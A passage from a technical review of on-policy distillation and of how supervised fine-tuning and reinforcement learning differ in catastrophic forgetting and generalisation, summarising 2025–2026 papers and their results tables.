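The three hard pushes, weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, average exactly to the soft one. SFT on a teacher's text and classical distillation therefore have the same optimum, and a soft target only removes the noise. That noise is large. One time in 20, the teacher writes "It", and SFT then pushes that token up by 0.80, even though the student already gives it four times the teacher's probability.

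This noise may explain a result in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The lab ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using responses sampled from the same model. The model already minimized the expected loss, yet its instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's distribution, so training on it changes the model and makes the fixed dataset off-policy. With soft targets from the original model, the first gradient would have been zero on every logit.

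### Reverse KL as a reward for every token

In on-policy distillation the student's own samples do the averaging, so the natural divergence is reverse KL. For whole responses it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the sum of the rewards $r_t$. A token's reward is positive if the teacher gives it more probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher gives it less.

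Unlike an ordinary reward, $r_t$ depends on $\theta$, so differentiating produces an extra term, $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. This is zero, for the same reason that training on unfiltered samples changes nothing on average. A policy gradient remains:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

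Each token gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, because it helped determine the text that follows, but not for earlier rewards, which it could not affect.

Most implementations keep only $r_t$. This is the gradient of the reverse KL at each position with the preceding text held fixed. In the three-token example, the rewards and the resulting average pushes are:

| | Paris | The | It |
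|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the student writes it | +0.34 | −0.18 | −1.39 |
| Average push on the logit | +0.25 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

The code for the method is close to that of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, but it drops the reward and replaces the reference model with the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab says the change can take one line of code.

In one example from the lab, a student model with 4 billion parameters treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

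A reward for the whole response would have penalised that answer, but it would have penalised every other token equally. Dropping later rewards, though, can leave an early decision without credit when its effects appear only later, as in a counterexample Song and Zheng describe. In practice the full sum is noisy. In one study they cite, it caused very large gradients and a rapid loss of variety, and an intermediate setting that discounted later rewards worked better. Thinking Machines Lab saw no benefit from including later rewards.

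A second choice is how much of the teacher's distribution to use. According to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), the most common version scores only the token the student sampled. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) instead uses the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. Summing over the whole vocabulary gives the same expected gradient as scoring sampled tokens, without the noise from sampling the next token.

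### What the experiments found

MiniLLM and generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) brought these ideas to language models in 2023. GKD lets the developer set both the share of training responses that the student writes and the divergence between student and teacher. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL for whole responses, which required safeguards. Without them, the student could quickly learn to write short, repetitive or meaningless text while the divergence kept falling. Short responses can lower the divergence because they have fewer tokens on which to differ from the teacher.

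Interest in on-policy distillation grew in 2025 after the Qwen3 team compared it with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab reprints their figures for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both methods started from the model in the first row.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
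| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with responses by QwQ-32B, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with SFT would have taken 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to generate the teacher's responses. This estimate extends a trend line to five times the data, and nobody ran the larger SFT to check it.

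The saving over reinforcement learning also depends on already having a good teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the same starting model in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. But the distillation needed the model that those 70 steps had produced. The lab interprets this to mean that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to find a good strategy, and that copying one takes little computation.

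Scoring every token also lets a developer reuse prompts. Training on 5,120 responses to a single math problem brought a student model close to its teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one prompt, by contrast, often just teaches the model the answer.

These comparisons change several things at once, since SFT uses the teacher's text, hard targets and forward KL. Zhao, Xin and colleagues varied the source of the text and the direction of the divergence separately, using the teacher's full distribution in every case. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL, by 2.45 points on average, but it made the student's output much less varied. When the student was trained on long responses, its entropy nearly collapsed and its answers often approached the length limit.

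The loss of variety mattered when reinforcement learning followed. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score of a student trained on its own text with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning. With forward KL, the student's score rose from about 40% to 45%. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning afterward may therefore prefer forward KL, even though the student scores lower at first.

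Their results also qualify the claim that on-policy training takes little computation. When responses were short and the teacher's probabilities were stored in advance, training on teacher text reached 38–40% on MATH500 with substantially less computation than training on student text. This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's finding, because that lab compared on-policy distillation with one-hot SFT on long reasoning traces.

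### The same model as its own teacher

A developer without a stronger model can make a teacher from the student by giving it extra context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher a prompt containing a demonstration and a request for a fresh response. The student is given only the question and writes the response used for training, and the teacher supplies the target at each token. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves as the student does.

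On a task that required the correct call to a software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples without a demonstration and 100% with the relevant one in its prompt. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original model than one fine-tuned on the demonstrations, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. As a teacher, the prompted model therefore gives the student correct answers in a style close to the student's own.

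Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could learn new facts this way, using articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. SFT on questions and answers about the articles reached 80% accuracy, and self-distillation reached 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and self-distillation 98%.

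The method also helps when demonstrations leave out the reasoning. After SFT on medical questions with only the answers, Olmo 3 7B Think wrote shorter responses and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning, because the teacher reasons before it answers even when the demonstration contains only an answer.

Part of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text. A student trained on responses written by the same prompted teacher, with hard or soft targets, did better than one trained with ordinary SFT but worse than one trained on-policy. The direction of the KL divergence mattered less than the theory suggests. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best.

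Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model uses a demonstration. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had a text in its prompt, even though they had none themselves. Masking the loss on the first few tokens removed most of these phrases. This mask selects tokens by position rather than by who wrote them.

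The teacher's context can contain something other than a demonstration. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the teacher gets a hint that the student doesn't see. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to train knowledge from a prompt into the weights.

### Merging specialists in the models of 2026

Several model reports from 2026 describe on-policy distillation as a way to combine models rather than to shrink one. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once can make a model better at one kind and worse at another, so developers train a specialist model for each kind and then train a single student to learn from all the specialists.

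*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced DeepSeek's earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method, using more than ten teachers. According to the report, scoring only the sampled tokens made gradients noisy and training often unstable, so DeepSeek computed the reverse KL over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Because storing all the logits for every position and teacher would take too much space, DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal vector for each position and recomputes the logits from it when needed.

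Upstage trained twelve specialist models as teachers for its Solar Open 2 model. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage did not simply run SFT on their responses because the student would get no guidance in the states that its own errors lead to. Each prompt goes to one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't add scoring work. The twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't fit on the accelerators together, so the system swaps them in one at a time.

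*GLM-5* (2026) describes a final round of distillation that recovers skills that later training stages had weakened. The teachers are checkpoints of the same model from earlier stages. The gap between teacher and student replaces GRPO's group-based advantage, so training needs only one response per prompt. *Muse Glimmer 30B* also describes on-policy distillation, with the teacher's distribution as the target at each token.

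### Where a teacher can't help

Many commercial models return text without token probabilities. A developer can still run SFT on that text, or use the teacher to judge whole responses, but can't compute $r_t$. Even with open weights, the teacher and student need a common vocabulary for their token probabilities to be directly comparable. If "Istanbul" is one token for the teacher and two for the student, their token probabilities refer to different events.

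On-policy distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That protects against the kind of exploitation that a flawed reward model allows, but if the teacher gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, a student that matches it perfectly will too. Nor does every step towards a better teacher necessarily improve the student. Song and Zheng cite a constructed case in which the teacher earns more reward than the student, but a step towards the teacher lowers the student's reward.

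With a fixed training budget, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them is too wide. Thinking Machines Lab found that Qwen3-8B worked slightly better as a teacher than Qwen3-32B. A teacher may also be least reliable after a long stretch of the student's errors, where the student needs it most. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the quality of supervision declines further into the student's text.

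The last difficulty is text that the student rarely or never writes. Suppose the student names Turkey's capital as Istanbul with probability 0.99 and Ankara with 0.001, while the teacher gives Istanbul 0.09 and Ankara 0.9. Forward KL pushes Ankara's logit up by 0.899. Reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.009, because its gradient is multiplied by the student's probability for Ankara. A developer who scores only sampled tokens would also see "Ankara" only about once in a thousand samples.

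Forward KL on the student's text fixes this for a single token, which may be why it worked best for Shenfeld and colleagues when the facts were new. But it can't supply a whole line of reasoning that begins with steps the student never takes. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first. For such changes, the teacher or a person has to write the text, so Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on 400,000 prompts before training the student on its own text.

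## Forgetting and generalisation: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several groups have found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and that its gains carry over less well to altered versions of the task. The cause could be whether the training text comes from the model itself or another source, whether wrong responses get negative coefficients, or which distribution the objective favours. Most comparisons change more than one of these.

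### The forgetting law

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction-following and code. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For mathematics and chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the SFT responses. Reinforcement learning on the language tasks used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

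The learning rate affects both learning and forgetting, so the comparison covered dozens of models trained with different settings and used the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly constant as scores on the new task improved. With SFT, high scores on the new task came with large losses on the old benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains came with considerable losses. On chemistry, SFT's trade-off looked the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

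A toy task made it practical to do the hundreds of training runs needed to find out what predicts forgetting. A small network first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. It was then fine-tuned on the digits alone, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Many different policies could therefore score perfectly, just as many different texts can answer a question. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

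Accuracy on the clothes fell along a single curve, whichever method they used, when they plotted it against

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Reverse KL did almost as well, at 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations at most 0.55. In the language models, the KL curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

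Shenfeld and colleagues call this relation an empirical forgetting law. It would be useful because a developer can measure the KL divergence on the new task, without any data from the old ones. They admit that they have no mechanism for the relation. The definition of KL doesn't explain why a larger divergence on chemistry prompts should make the model worse at writing code.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

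SFT moves the model towards the answers in its dataset, however unusual they were for the model, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this for a reward of 0 or 1. Keeping only the model's correct samples gives the distribution closest to the current model, in reverse KL, among all those that are always correct. If each round of training fits that distribution as well as possible, and the set of available policies has a suitable shape, repeated rounds converge to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting model.

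Neural networks don't generally meet the condition on shape, and small gradient steps favour answers that are already common. In the earlier example, where A and B are correct and C is wrong, expected REINFORCE steps taken directly on the logits would lower B's probability from 0.10 to about 0.03 by the time C's had fallen to 0.01. The nearest policy with the same success rate would raise B's probability to 0.165. Reinforcement learning therefore stays fairly close to the starting model but doesn't find the closest solution.

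If forgetting depends on closeness to the starting model, SFT should forget little when its labels come from the perfectly accurate policy nearest that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the toy task, where they could calculate that policy, which they call the oracle. If the starting network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.3 and "9" with 0.2, the oracle drops the wrong label, "9", and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. SFT on labels drawn from the oracle forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In the toy task, then, SFT's loss caused no extra forgetting when its data came from a distribution close to the starting model.

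### Testing the negative coefficients

SFT and GRPO differ in both the text they train on and the coefficients they apply to it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Positive coefficients only | Positive and negative |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Text from other models | SFT | SimPO |

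1–0 REINFORCE gives each correct response a coefficient of 1 and each wrong one 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own newly sampled correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small KL divergence. SimPO, the preference loss, behaved much like SFT, although it lowered the probability of wrong answers.

The similar results of the two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, are not very surprising. A baseline doesn't change the expected gradient on fresh samples, so the methods differ mainly in noise and in how they weight prompts. The comparison between the two off-policy methods is more informative. Negative coefficients gave no protection against forgetting there, although the comparison covers only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

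In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with more tasks and models. They trained on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The SFT responses came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

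| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

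REINFORCE often learned less than SFT, which could explain some of the difference in forgetting. But on Countdown with Qwen, REINFORCE learned slightly more than SFT and forgot nothing, while SFT lost 29.2 points on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

### A rival explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text as input, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. The table includes MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test that wasn't part of the training.

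| Training | Average on the seven tasks | Average fall from each task's best score | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| SFT, one task after another | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| SFT, all tasks together | 62.9 | – | 33.2 |
| GRPO, one task after another | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 |

SFT lowered the MMLU-Pro score even when the model trained on all the tasks together, so the order of training isn't the main cause of that loss. The comparison has two weaknesses. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's, and GRPO learned much less on some tasks. For example, on questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2 and GRPO at 41.3.

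Like Chen and colleagues, Lai and colleagues found that the KL penalty was not the main protection against forgetting. Without it, the average was 59.5, although training became unstable and needed several restarts. Training without written reasoning gave 59.4. They attribute the protection to GRPO's selective updates, since prompts that the model always or never solves have zero advantage. SFT pushes towards the demonstration in both cases.

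Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this account as a claim about negative examples, and Chen and colleagues as a claim about how GRPO estimates advantages. The results with REINFORCE count against both versions, because that method has no group baseline and still caused little forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts that the model had never solved in a few attempts, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. This is also hard to reconcile with their account, because those prompts supposedly cause little or no update, so removing them should have made little difference.

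Selective updating may still contribute, since REINFORCE with a reward of 0 also makes no update on a prompt that the model never solves. On such prompts, its effect can't be separated from that of on-policy sampling, because the model has no correct answer of its own to learn from.

### The model's own answers can go stale

The oracle result suggests fine-tuning on rejection-sampled answers, which takes little compute. By the theorem above, the closest perfect policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, and rejection sampling draws from exactly that distribution. Chen and colleagues tried a single round with five responses per prompt, a method they called Self-SFT, but it failed badly. The table shows the loss on other tasks and the estimated KL divergence from the starting model for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

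| Training | MMLU: loss | MMLU: KL | Countdown: loss | Countdown: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| SFT on the larger model's text | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |

Self-SFT drew its data from the closest correct distribution and still ended far from the starting model, probably because a few one-hot samples per prompt represent that distribution poorly. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same kind of damage when it ran SFT on a model's own unfiltered text. Sampling noise is a much smaller problem in the toy task, which has only ten labels. A learning rate ten times lower reduced Self-SFT's forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

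Generating new responses at the start of each pass solved most of the problem. Two Qwen models trained this way reached accuracy comparable to or higher than SFT's on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no more forgetting than under GRPO. SFT on text saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. The training text apparently needs to change as the model does, but it can lag by many updates. Developers can therefore generate text once per pass, which takes less compute than doing so at every step.

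*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that forgetting in SFT comes from tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. It finds many of these tokens in ordinary SFT data but few in text the model generated. Masking them nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks, though it also blocks useful corrections.

### The direction of the KL divergence

The third possible cause is the objective, which is a forward KL for SFT and a reverse KL for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. SFT forgets more, even though forward KL would usually be expected to preserve old behaviour better because it penalises a model for missing any part of the target.

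Chen and colleagues examined this with bell curves in place of a language model. The target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak in reaching the new one under forward KL, and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, it still lost 0.12 under forward KL, while training with reverse KL moved the spare peak and left the old one largely intact. The model also began to forget under reverse KL when the new target was far away. So the direction of the divergence doesn't determine the result without further assumptions about the model.

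*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for a model that mixes an old and a new distribution, the optimal weight on the old distribution is zero if SFT sees only new data. This is because any probability left on old behaviour lowers the likelihood of the new data. But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that, in one such theoretical comparison, the reverse-KL objective's target includes the old behaviour and the forward-KL objective's target does not. A difference in forgetting then reflects the targets as well as the direction of the KL divergence.

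The mixture also leaves out the prompt. A language model receives mathematics and chemistry questions in different prompts, and the SFT loss on chemistry doesn't depend on how the model answers mathematics questions. Training on one kind of prompt can therefore cause forgetting on another only through the shared parameters, which neither the bell curves nor the mixture describes.

### How far the law holds

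KL on the new task has predicted forgetting less well outside the original experiments. Across Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. It separated GRPO from both kinds of SFT but didn't reliably rank the two kinds. For example, in the MMLU columns above, Self-SFT has the smaller KL divergence but more forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two datasets. Models with a larger KL divergence tended to forget more on one dataset, but on the other, a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was calculated from only six trained models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of an earlier task than an SFT model did, although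 the reinforcement learning model's output had moved further in KL divergence.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the law should measure KL divergence on the old task instead of the new one. Performance on an old task can fall only if the model's behaviour on that task changes, and they prove that KL on the old task bounds how far performance can fall. KL on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks have similar prompts. Measuring KL on the old tasks is difficult because, as Shenfeld and colleagues had pointed out, nobody has a complete list of a general model's old tasks.

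### Newer tasks and larger models

Luo and colleagues also suspect that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than their model, so its pretraining data may have included related material. Luo and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five image-based tasks released in 2025, one after another.

| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five | General benchmarks (59.5 before training) |
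|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| Their method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

SFT lost 22 points. GRPO lost about 11 and GSPO 14, so on-policy training didn't prevent forgetting. The paper's own method, which penalises changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, lost about 2 points without storing any old data. SFT still forgot more than reinforcement learning in this harder test, but reinforcement learning no longer showed the near absence of forgetting reported in the earlier studies.

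Reinforcement learning can even make a model worse on some of the prompts it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked 500 mathematical training prompts and found that growing declines in performance on some offset continuing gains on others. The share of prompts the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell. The declines on coding prompts were small.

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used somewhat larger ones, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Qwen3-32B generated the SFT demonstrations for both. Forgetting affected a much broader range of tests in Gemma than in the Qwen student, which the paper attributes to the poorer match between Gemma and its teacher. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the Qwen student even scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.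 This fits the view that the distance between the training text and the model's own output matters more than whether the method is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. These results are still far from evidence about the largest models, which Shenfeld and colleagues list as an open question.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Researchers also disagree about how well the two methods generalise to changed versions of the new task, which is a separate question from whether they cause forgetting of old ones. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, they trained the model with compass directions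 and tested it with relative ones such as "left". Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in per cent, or per-step accuracy for navigation with new directions.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
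| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT made every result worse and reinforcement learning improved every one, though only by 3 to 4 points on the card game with new values. The improvement also depended on feedback from a checker, which the model could use to revise its answer. On the text version of that test, the gain was 0.5 points with one check and 6.0 with ten.

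Reinforcement learning needed SFT first. Without it, the base model wrote such long, unstructured replies that the checker could not extract an answer, and all runs failed. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule.

### Changing the prompts and the demonstrations

The training prompts in these experiments always stated the same rule, so a model could ignore it without increasing its training loss. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was the problem in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

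After SFT on demonstrations with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the models were asked to answer with numbers instead, and their success rate fell to zero. When the prompt stayed the same but answers were scored by the old words, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but was not following the instruction to use numbers.

The remedy was to vary the rule in the training prompts, for example by naming the four moves with random words. A separate change was to replace bare answers with written reasoning. The table shows Qwen's success rates in per cent.

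| Training | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 89 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning | 80 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the model's failures on renamed moves. But on the card test that Chu and colleagues had used (last column), varied prompts raised success only from 6% to 7%, and a large improvement required reasoning. The varied training rules never gave a face card a value above 10, and the model apparently couldn't do the new arithmetic without writing out steps.

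The reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same task, with wrong answers filtered out. The best SFT results therefore copy a policy that reinforcement learning had found. They show that SFT's loss can produce a model that generalises, given suitable text, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it trained on. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, which included the changed versions. A developer can't do this for changes nobody has anticipated.

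### When to stop

The choice of checkpoint strongly affects the comparison between SFT and RL. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card experiment with the same Llama model and measured accuracy throughout SFT. Accuracy under the new card values peaked early and then declined, while loss and accuracy under the training rule kept improving. Chu and colleagues had compared SFT with RL after this decline.

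Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost accuracy but rarely exceeded SFT's early peak. It helped only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the success rate, which must be about 40% to 80% for PPO to get a balanced mix of rewards.

A broader experiment showed the same pattern. It used SFT on Open-R1, a public set of reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, and averaged scores on six tests of other abilities.

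| Model | SFT's best checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning creates a general ability that SFT can't. Early stopping is still not an easy substitute, because the ordinary validation loss doesn't show when the peak occurs. A developer would need tests that differ from the training data in the right way. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy on the task itself. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7 on mathematics at the early checkpoint and 62.9 after reinforcement learning.

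### Checking and generating

If SFT on the right text works so well, what does reinforcement learning add in principle? *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this for preference data. The offline route fits a policy directly to preference pairs, as DPO does. The online route fits a reward model to the same pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it.

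Suppose the reward functions the developer could fit are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies. Reward modelling and DPO then search the same set of functions for the one that best explains the same human choices. The best reward model is therefore the implicit reward of DPO's solution, and online reinforcement learning against it with the same KL penalty has that solution as its optimum. Sampling new responses adds no information about what people prefer, because they are scored only by the reward model.

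In practice online methods often do better, so at least one premise must be false. Swamy and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that checking an answer is easier than generating one. For example, when making 24 from the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, checking that $(7-5) \times 10 + 4 = 24$ takes three operations, but finding that expression may mean searching through up to 7,680 arrangements of the numbers, operations and brackets. A rule for checking may therefore be simpler than a rule for generating, and take fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then need only search policies that do well under some simple checker, while the offline method searches all policies. When Swamy and colleagues reduced a summarisation task to two-word summaries, which makes generating about as easy as checking, the online advantage disappeared.

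The theorem assumes that both stages reach their exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real training, and that the sets of rewards and policies match, which is a mathematical convenience. It is also hard to say in advance whether a neural reward model is "simpler" than a policy, particularly when both have billions of parameters. So the theorem is best used to rule out one explanation, that on-policy sampling creates new information about preferences.

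It doesn't cover the experiments on cards, mathematics and code, where a program written by developers gives each sampled response a new and reliable score. In *RL's Razor*, GRPO received 64 of these scores per prompt, whereas SFT received one demonstration for most prompts. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage on the new task may therefore come from the difference in information, and not only from the difference in updates.

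The idea of a gap still helps explain Lin and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning did the difficult search using a checker that took little compute, and SFT could then copy what it had found. However, the theorem doesn't cover forgetting, because it concerns the optimum on the training prompts, which don't include the old tasks.
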